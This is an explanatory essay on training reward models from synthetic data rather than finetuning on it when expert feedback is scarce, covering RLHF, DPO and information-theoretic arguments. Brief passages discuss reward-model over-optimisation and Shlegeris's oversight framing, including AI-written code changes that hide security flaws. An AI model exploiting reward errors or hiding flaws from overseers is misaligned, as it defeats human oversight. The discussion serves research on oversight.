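# Training reward models on synthetic data instead of finetuning directly on it, and why sparse feedback favours this

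## Two uses for model-generated training data

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. They then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to follow instructions, hold a conversation or do a particular job well. Post-training needs data about what good output looks like. At first people had to supply this data because only they could write good enough answers or give reliable enough feedback, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Language models now produce much of it, and what they produce is called synthetic data.

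Developers can use synthetic data in two ways. They can train a model to imitate it token by token, which is supervised finetuning (SFT). Or they can use it to train a reward model, which reads text and outputs a score. The model they want to improve then makes its own attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The claim at issue is that the second use is better when trusted feedback is scarce. This feedback consists of the hard-to-obtain judgments that developers want the model to satisfy, such as an expert's opinion or a real-world result.

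### An example: research plans

Suppose a group wants to train a model to write good research plans. Given a research goal, the model sets out what to test, how to test it and what to compare the result with. The group has 50,000 prompts, each stating one goal, and a strong general-purpose model that can cheaply write or criticise any number of plans. The group can afford 500 expert judgments. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions (here, the tokens).

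The figures are invented, but the problem is real. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans for goals that a language model had extracted from published papers, 6,872 of them in machine learning. To evaluate the result, they recruited 25 experts and allowed 45 minutes for each comparison of two plans. Having three experts assess each of 100 goals took 225 hours, which was feasible only once, at the end. At that rate, the hypothetical group's 500 judgments would take 375 hours.

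Five hundred is also very few by the standards of reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to write 1,000-word plans for AI alignment experiments, using about 300 research proposals as prompts and a stronger language model in place of the human expert. When they trained directly on the stronger model's scores, as a baseline for methods that need less expert feedback, they used on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. The group also cannot replace its experts with an automatic checker, because a research plan has no answer that a program could verify, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym*, so reinforcement learning still needs a critic to judge the plans.

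### Imitating a response

In supervised finetuning the developers start from a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that they want the policy to reproduce. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each token of $y$ given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response:

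$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the target plan opens with "Randomly assign schools", and the policy gives those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 ≈ 3.22. Most of the loss comes from "schools", which has the lowest probability, so training mostly raises the probability of "schools" in that position.

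The loss doesn't measure whether the plan is good. It treats the whole target as correct, so a dull heading adds as much to the loss as the choice of a control group if the policy assigned both the same probability. Someone has to judge quality earlier, when choosing which responses go into the dataset.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A reader may see at once which of two plans is sounder without being able to write either.

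To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose plan A has a control group and scores 2.0, while plan B has none and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that an expert would choose A about 82 times in 100.

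The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the actual label. If the expert chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the expert chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about four and a half times as strongly. Lambert stresses that only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

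Developers build such a scorer by taking a language model and adding a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, describes a reward model trained to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds are the difference between the two scores (1.5 in the example, or odds of about 4.5 to 1).

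Some graders are language models that follow written instructions. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of their starting model to check each plan against ten requirements, and the reward was the fraction it judged satisfied. Such a grader supplies the reward during training, as a Bradley-Terry reward model does, but it needs no preference pairs.

### Raising the score

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy on its own responses. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Goel and colleagues, for instance, sampled eight plans for each goal and rewarded each plan relative to the other seven. Developers use reinforcement learning for this because choosing a token is a discrete step, so they cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's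 parameters.

The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of reinforcement learning. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the penalty on that response is $\beta \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1.

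The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write plan A and plan B, and A scores 1.5 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes A about 4.5 times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is about 20 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is more than three million to 1.

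Training with a small $\beta$ therefore relies heavily on the reward model's scores, but any reason to trust those scores comes from text resembling the starting model's. On very different text the scores may be wrong, and hard training can then cause over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality, as measured by trusted feedback, falls. The penalty also preserves some variety in what the policy writes. According to Lambert, most systems of this kind use the penalty as of 2026, but training can work without it. When Goel and colleagues removed it in a test on a small policy, the share of requirements that the policy's plans satisfied rose from 23.3% to 29.7%, as graded by a stronger model.

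When the preference labels come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early version is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first finetuned the language model GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

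InstructGPT was trained with supervised finetuning and then reinforcement learning, which is still the common order. Preferring to train a reward model on synthetic data therefore doesn't rule out imitation. The disagreement is over whether to use the synthetic data for finetuning or for training the reward model.

### Using preferences without reinforcement learning

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four plans for one goal score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy does not change, so every new prompt requires N responses.

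Developers can also finetune the policy on the responses a reward model scores highest, a method known as rejection sampling. This combines the two uses, since the reward model selects the responses and the policy then learns to imitate them. The selection method affects which prompts are represented in the training data. In a small example of Lambert's, with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the best response per prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the five best scores overall keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another.

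Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Its starting point is the formula for the ideal policy above. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward of a response as $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so that quantity cancels, and the loss on a pair in which A beat B becomes

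$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the change is stronger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. In this basic form, though, the policy learns only from a fixed set of pairs and gets no score for new text it writes during training.

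### What "synthetic" covers

"Synthetic data" covers three kinds of data. A model can write the responses, as in Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 collection of 52,000 examples for finetuning. A model can supply only the labels, for instance by choosing the better of two plans that people wrote. Or a model can do both, as in UltraFeedback, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Even InstructGPT's preference data, which used human rankings, was already half synthetic because models had written the text being ranked.

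One batch of model output can serve either use. If the strong general model both wrote and scored the four plans with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the group could use them for supervised finetuning by keeping the first plan as a target and discarding the rest. For a reward model, the same four plans yield six preference pairs, and the weak plans are useful as examples of worse plans. Over all 50,000 prompts, that makes 50,000 targets or 300,000 pairs, although six pairs from one ranking carry much less information than six independent comparisons would. In finetuning, the policy learns the strong model's wording, whereas reinforcement learning can train it without the strong model's plans, using only scores for the plans it writes itself.

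Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training, did both. A model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and the developers finetuned on the revisions. Separately, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and the developers used those choices as the preference data for reinforcement learning.

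Much of the appeal of model-generated labels is their price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. Labelling the 300,000 pairs would cost the group under $3,000 with a model and at least $300,000 with people. These prices are for ordinary comparisons, and an expert who spends 45 minutes comparing two research plans will cost far more.

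### What the group could do

The most direct approach is to have the strong model write a plan for each of the 50,000 prompts, then finetune the policy on those plans. The group could use the expert judgments to choose the strong model's instructions, or to filter out the kinds of plan that experts dislike. A more cautious version would finetune only on plans that an expert had approved, which leaves at most 500 examples.

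If the group prefers a reward model, it could train one on only 500 expert comparisons. It could also have the strong model label pairs of plans across all the prompts, train the reward model on those, and use the experts to correct its errors. With either reward model, it could run reinforcement learning, finetune on the policy's best-scoring plans, or use best-of-N without changing the policy. It could also train the policy directly on the preference pairs with DPO. Finetuning first and then running reinforcement learning is another option, which Ouyang and colleagues used.

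The group must also decide when to use the judgments. It could use them all at the start, on plans from the untrained policy, or in batches during training, on the policy's latest plans, as Ye and Benton did. It must reserve some of the 500 for a final test, because otherwise it can't reliably tell whether the plans got better.

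## What sparse feedback is, and the argument from it

Feedback can be sparse in two ways. It is sparse across outputs when only a small share of the policy's outputs ever receives trusted feedback. For example, if the policy writes one plan for each of the group's 50,000 prompts, the 500 expert judgments will cover only 1 plan in 100. Feedback is sparse within an output when a long output receives a single score at its end that doesn't show which steps earned it. Maths problems with known answers are a common case. A program can check every answer, but a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't show where the reasoning failed.

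Feedback on some work is sparse in both ways. Suppose a policy runs a research project for a month, and a senior scientist then decides whether the result is worth publishing. The policy takes thousands of steps and receives one verdict. The scientist can review perhaps 20 such projects a year, while the developers can run thousands. A reward model trained on the scientist's verdicts could score the projects that nobody reviewed. If it scores only finished projects, though, training still gives a wasted week as much credit as a productive one in the same project. To credit them separately, the developers would need something like a process reward model, which scores each step.

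### Counting bits

Information theory gives a way to compare kinds of feedback. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A label marking the better of two plans therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable. A pass/fail result, where a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

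bits. That is 1 bit when half of the attempts pass, 0.47 when a tenth do, and about 0.08 when 1% do. A policy that nearly always fails learns very little from failing again.

Every token in a demonstration carries information. If the policy assigned probability $q$ to a token, seeing that token supplies $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is the finetuning loss in base 2. If the three words "Randomly assign schools" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, they would carry 1 + 0.32 + 3.32 ≈ 4.6 bits, which is more than four expert comparisons could supply. A plan of 1,300 tokens averaging one bit per token would carry 1,300 bits.

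Most of those bits concern wording, so a fairer count includes only the information about which outputs succeed. If 1% of the policy's attempts pass, one passing demonstration narrows what the policy might write to the successful 1%, which is worth $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. The policy would need about 82 pass/fail results to get as much information. A demonstration is therefore still far more informative than a single pass/fail result, but by much less than the raw count suggests.

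Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this accounting to real training runs. The company wanted to know how few parameters could be trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In supervised learning, the information in an episode (one complete attempt at a task) grows with the number of tokens. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, it stays at around one bit, because the training signal is a single number, the attempt's reward relative to its group's average. With thousands of tokens per episode, a model absorbs roughly 1,000 times less information per token in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

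One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest version of LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter model used has 3 million parameters, ample capacity for that much information, and training only these worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, learned about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes.

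A model learns less per token as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of its initial training on text. Reasoning problems that take more than 10,000 tokens yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a task that would take a person an hour or two requires a million tokens per attempt, so the model would gain less than one bit per million tokens. He cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that a model trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly, at one bit per project.

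Ord describes these figures as upper limits. A model may not absorb all the available information, and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is much less useful than knowing whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, although Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades every token the policy writes, raises the limit much further but requires a stronger model worth imitating.

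### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works very well on language models, even though its rewards provide few bits of information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, attribute this to the way rewards separate signal from noise. When a policy makes $k$ attempts at a problem, it produces thousands of tokens of new text, but the useful information is all in the rewards and comes to at most $k$ bits. Over many attempts, features of the text that help it succeed go together with high reward, while irrelevant features appear in good and bad attempts alike, so their effects cancel. A demonstration has no rewards to show which features matter, so finetuning must store the useful structure and the incidental wording together.

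They tested the idea by restricting how much training could change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths word problems while adjusting as few as 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% when adjusting 13 numbers, and to 95% with 120. Supervised finetuning reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

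The comparison only partly generalizes. The finetuning data was not the model's own text, and Morris and colleagues note that imitating model outputs may behave differently. They also mention evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems during their initial training, in which case a small update would have an unusually large effect. For hard-to-judge tasks, the reward is the bigger difference. In this experiment, a program compared each answer with the known one, so a high reward always meant a correct answer. A reward model makes mistakes, and the same averaging that accumulates useful features will also accumulate any feature the reward model wrongly rewards.

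The experiment also shows that a policy can need many judgments to learn a small amount of information. The whole improvement fits in thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits. Learning them took three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 scored attempts. A program can score that many attempts at almost no cost, but an expert who spent 45 minutes on each would need 67,500 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work.

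### Counting only the trusted bits

A demonstration therefore carries more information per sample, which seems to favour finetuning when feedback is sparse. If a group can collect only 500 samples, it should presumably prefer samples that carry 1,300 bits each to samples that carry one bit each.

Demonstrations would provide denser feedback than comparisons if experts wrote them. In the synthetic case the strong model writes them, so nearly all of the 1,300 bits describe what that model tends to write. An expert who approves or rejects a synthetic plan adds at most one bit. Reviewing 500 synthetic plans therefore supplies up to 500 bits of expert judgment, the same as 500 comparisons, so demonstrations have no density advantage when only trusted feedback is counted.

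The remaining question is how much use each method can make of those 500 bits. If the group finetunes on the approved plans, each approval affects one plan. The group could instead train a model to predict which of the other 49,500 plans the experts would approve, but that model would be a reward model. The group trains it once and can then score any number of outputs, including plans that the policy won't write until late in training.

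However, a million scores from a reward model trained on 500 expert comparisons still contain at most 500 bits about what the experts think. Anything else the scores get right must come from what the underlying language model had already learned or from synthetic labels. The case for training reward models on synthetic data depends on those labels being good.

### From efficient feedback to human preferences

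Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out much of this reasoning in the essay *Efficient feedback*. His example is a system that answers questions. Its developers could train it to imitate answers written by people, and they could reuse that dataset for every later system. But under imitation, an answer earns no credit if it is unlike the human one, which discards most of the structure of the task. A system trained this way won't learn to use stiff, formulaic language where that is its clearest way to explain something, to outperform people on questions that are easy for it, or to give an adequate but incomplete answer when it has no good one.

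Rating the system's own answers avoids these problems, but the ratings apply only to that system, and as it improves it gives new answers that need new ratings. Christiano proposes training an evaluator to predict the ratings while the system trains. He suggests that the evaluator might compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, because it can keep making the same kind of comparison as the standard rises.

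Researchers call the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The policy's performance counts on every episode, but the policy sees its reward on only a small fraction of them. The simplest approach is to ignore the other episodes, which makes learning very slow. A better method would learn from them too, ideally almost as fast as if the policy saw every reward. One way is to train a model on the episodes with known rewards and use it to estimate the reward on the rest. In an active version, the policy or its developers choose which episodes to have judged.

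*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work on tasks that were demanding at the time. Its policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games without access to the true reward or score. The policy and the reward model trained at the same time. While the policy acted, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned from all the choices so far, with its predicted rewards summed over each clip.

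The human raters judged less than 1% of what the policy did. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, which nobody had a reward function for. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their method reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

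The method dealt with both kinds of sparsity. The reward model learned to split a clip's value among its moments, so a judgment about a whole clip became a reward at every step. People also judged clips instead of complete episodes, which would have taken about ten times as long to compare.

The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. On Qbert, a policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

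When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some policies behaved strangely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained policy, and it received no new feedback as the play changed. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout reinforcement learning.

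This supports the idea that a reward model allows a lot of training from few judgments, but the tasks were easy to judge and had simple goals. The true rewards in the robotics tasks were mostly linear functions of distances, positions and speeds, and there is no such formula for a good research plan. At 45 minutes per comparison, 700 comparisons of plans would take 525 hours, somewhat more than the research group has available, and 5,500 would take over 4,000 hours. The experiment also didn't compare reward modelling with imitation of a capable model, since no such model was available.

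### Oversight as a budget

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) describes a situation in which people could understand any one of a very capable AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for them to do this every time. Shlegeris argues that this situation is more central than the one often discussed, in which the AI's actions are too subtle for any person to understand. For example, a programmer can eventually find out whether an AI-written change to a codebase hides a security flaw, but nobody can spend days on each of 100,000 such changes.

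Developers must therefore decide how much human effort to spend on each action, and that amount determines which flaws they catch. Better oversight methods catch more flaws for the same effort. On this view, the group's experts can tell good plans from bad ones, but the group can't pay for enough of their time.

The argument for training reward models on synthetic data follows from this, and it has four premises:

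1. Trusted judgment is the bottleneck. Developers can generate far more outputs than trusted judges can assess.
2. Learning to score outputs takes fewer trusted judgments than learning to write them.
3. Synthetic data can teach most of what a reward model needs, leaving trusted feedback to correct it.
4. Developers can optimise the policy against that reward model without exploiting its errors.

The argument needs all four premises. If judgment were plentiful, experts could score every output and the group would need no reward model. If scoring were as hard to learn as writing, the group might as well use its judgments to train the policy directly. If synthetic data taught a reward model little, the model would have only 500 bits of guidance beyond its earlier training. And if reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's errors, high scores would no longer indicate good plans. None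 of the premises requires reinforcement learning to be efficient per token, so Ord's figures on computing power use don't refute the argument.

### Is trusted judgment the bottleneck?

Judgment isn't the main constraint for many tasks. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run the tests on a piece of code, so developers can score every attempt. Judgment also isn't the main constraint when the policy almost never succeeds. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, each result provides about 0.01 bits of information even if judging takes no effort, so the policy needs better starting abilities before it needs more feedback.

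For research plans, expert feedback can cost far more than generation. If a plan costs one cent to generate and $100 of an expert's time to judge, judging one plan costs as much as generating 10,000. At those prices, Ye and Benton's baseline of around 100,000 scored outputs would cost $1,000 to generate and $10 million to judge.

However, if developers need fewer labels, they can spend more of a fixed budget on each. A million dollars spread over 500 labels is $2,000 each, enough for ten hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour. In that time, the specialist could check a plan's calculations, read the prior work and perhaps run a pilot. Shlegeris himself says that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and pay much more for each.

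Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off for yes-or-no questions about short texts. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak label, which came from a small language model, at 10 cents. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels followed by the correct ones. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money depended on how much there was:

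| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| $64 or less | weak labels only |
| $256 to $512 | many weak labels and some correct ones |
| $1,024 or more | correct labels only |

In these units, the research group's 500 judgments amount to a $500 budget, which falls in the middle row. That fits the plan of training a reward model on synthetic labels and correcting it with expert ones. The pattern changed little when Mallen and Belrose varied the price of a weak label. But their weak labels still depended on trusted judgment, because they had first trained the small model on 8,000 correct labels, which the research group doesn't have.

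Model size also matters. On a set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels. A large enough model may therefore need only a few careful labels and no weak ones, at least on questions that resemble its initial training data.

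Labelling each item several times can also waste effort. It is common practice to do this and take a majority vote, but Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that when a fixed number of noisy labels is used to find the more accurate of two classifiers, it is better to label more items once each. For the judgments the group keeps back for its final test, this suggests getting one expert's opinion on each of 150 plans instead of three opinions on each of 50. It isn't a reason to avoid the ten-hour review, though, because a vote among hurried readers won't reveal a flaw that all of them miss.

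Expensive labels are also slow to arrive. If 100 specialists share 500 judgments, and each judgment takes one specialist five working days, the last label arrives after 25 working days. Training must either pause or continue while the specialists assess plans the policy no longer writes. Shlegeris notes that training on a policy's current outputs suffers when labels arrive late, and the Pong players are an example of what can go wrong when feedback covers only old behaviour. A reward model at least provides scores for the policy's outputs in the meantime.

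The reply therefore changes what kind of judgments to collect, but they remain scarce. It would defeat the premise only if the policy itself could learn from a few hundred careful labels. Mallen and Belrose trained classifiers, and a classifier that learns from ten examples is encouraging for training a reward model. The policies trained by reinforcement learning needed far more data, with 90,000 scored attempts at word problems and around 100,000 scored outputs for research plans. If 500 scored plans were enough, the group could have its experts judge every plan the policy wrote during training and would not need a reward model.

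## Whether scoring is easier to learn than writing

The argument's second premise is that learning to score outputs takes fewer trusted judgments than learning to write them. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, seems to count against this premise, because processing a dataset can't add information about its source. A reward model can therefore at best preserve the information about the experts in the group's 500 comparisons, and it may lose some. DPO avoids this loss by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

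In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this objection, but in their experiments training a reward model first still works better.

### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

The theorem compares two ways of training a policy on the same preference pairs. The direct route fits the policy to the pairs, as DPO does. The two-stage route fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy to score higher under that model. Under idealised conditions, both routes produce the same policy.

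The proof relies on the fact, which DPO also uses, that a policy's log probabilities can serve as scores in the Bradley-Terry model. It takes three steps:

1. The direct route finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log probabilities, used as scores, best predict the labels.
2. The two-stage route finds the reward model that best predicts the same labels. If the available reward models are exactly the scorers that policies can express, this is the same search with the same loss, so it has the same answer: $\hat r(y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$.
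3. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score plus entropy, a measure of variety that stands in for the KL penalty here. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$. Since $e^{\log \hat\pi} = \hat\pi$, that policy is $\hat\pi$ again.

Suppose only three plans are possible, and direct finetuning gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The matching reward model scores them −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and reinforcement learning on those scores recovers the original probabilities.

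The result holds for any number of comparisons, regardless of how well they cover the possible responses. It assumes that each stage finds the exact optimum and that the policy and reward model classes match. The second assumption is fairly realistic, since developers usually build both models from the same language model. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, provided the policy class contains the ideal policy.

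Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, an imitation method that treats the demonstration as the better response and the policy's own attempt as the worse one. In a simple version of SPIN, the policy's attempts cancel out on average, so training is equivalent to ordinary supervised finetuning.

### The two routes in practice

To test the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and about 93,000 preference pairs labelled by people. The policy and the reward model started from the same finetuned checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. Both routes trained the policy with DPO. On the direct route, the policy trained on the human-labelled pairs. On the two-stage route, it wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained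 on the best and worst.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The two-stage route also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same pairs, and by more than a second pass of DPO did. To check that the policies weren't just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers also computed the objective that both routes are meant to optimise, and the two-stage route did better on that too.

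This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the pairs contain. A training method may extract much less than that, and direct training evidently missed information in the pairs that a reward model could use. The difference is puzzling because the models, data and optimiser were the same.

### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is that feedback on what the policy currently writes is more useful than feedback on older text. Swamy and colleagues object that the new feedback came from a reward model fitted to the old pairs, so it contained no new human judgments. In principle, the best policy could be computed from the reward model without sampling from the current policy.

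Direct methods may also do worse partly because they fail to keep the policy close to its starting model. But both routes used the same regulariser in these experiments, and other researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap.

Extra samples might also make optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. Filling in more cells of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers had the policy summarise additional posts and the reward model rank the results. This nearly tripled the training data but barely raised the win rate.

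Perhaps reward models can make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues agree that they can for some problems, such as a maze. To learn to score routes, a model needs some comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall is preferred to one that doesn't. To learn to walk the maze from comparisons, it needs examples that show the best direction in every cell. In a 20-by-20 maze, that means learning 400 directions, while the scoring rule still has only two conditions.

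They tested this explanation on summaries by replacing the varied human-labelled pairs with a narrow set, in which the finetuned policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better one. The two-stage route still improved a policy that had already been through DPO, but when both routes started from the finetuned checkpoint, the two performed about equally well. In that case the reward model was mostly relabelling the same kind of summary, because the policy had written the original pairs too. This is consistent with the idea that feedback on current outputs matters. It also suggests that if the group's experts judge plans written by the current policy, one round of DPO might do as well as one round with a reward model.

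A fifth possibility is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. This can't be the full explanation, because the separate reward model was more accurate even on held-out pairs similar to its training data.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, in which recognising a good output is easier than producing one. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary. A policy that writes good summaries is more complicated, because the right probability for each token depends on how good the possible continuations are. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the same network could represent both. Fitting a reward model therefore takes relatively few comparisons to find a simple scorer. Reinforcement learning then uses that scorer to train the policy, which takes computing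 power but no more human judgments.

In effect, the two-stage route searches only policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, while the direct route searches all policies, including many that fit the labels but are not optimal for any simple scorer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the direct route could search only the smaller set, the two routes would again give the same result, assuming the policy class can represent the optimum. The only known practical way to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

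### Tests that remove the gap

If scoring summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes for best-of-N. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

They then changed the task so that scoring would be no simpler than writing. In one test, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. The two-stage route beat DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. GPT-4o supplied the labels, but the change of judge probably doesn't explain the small gain, because GPT-4o also supplied them in the narrow-data experiment, where full-length summaries did improve.

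The other test made scoring more complicated by replacing the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the new one. To learn this score, a model would have to memorise the reference for each post, and it could then simply write that reference out. The two-stage route did no better than DPO. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

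These are good tests because the explanation predicted both results, and the alternatives don't obviously predict them. But the tests cover only summarisation with fairly small models, and two-word summaries may leave too little room for improvement for any method to stand out. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one they found the least evidence against. They expect the gap to be wider for long tasks that need planning, such as those done by AI agents, but didn't test any.

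### How many judgments each route needs

It matters to the group whether the advantage holds when labels are scarce. Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of their 93,000 pairs. The reward model's advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points, so it held with less data but didn't grow.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, offer a theory of how the number of comparisons matters. They describe each response by $d$ features and suppose that people's preferences depend on only $k$ of them, as a phone buyer might care about price and a few other things. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a separate reward model can shrink in proportion to

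$$\frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{while the error of the scorer implied by DPO is at least proportional to} \qquad \frac{d}{n}.$$

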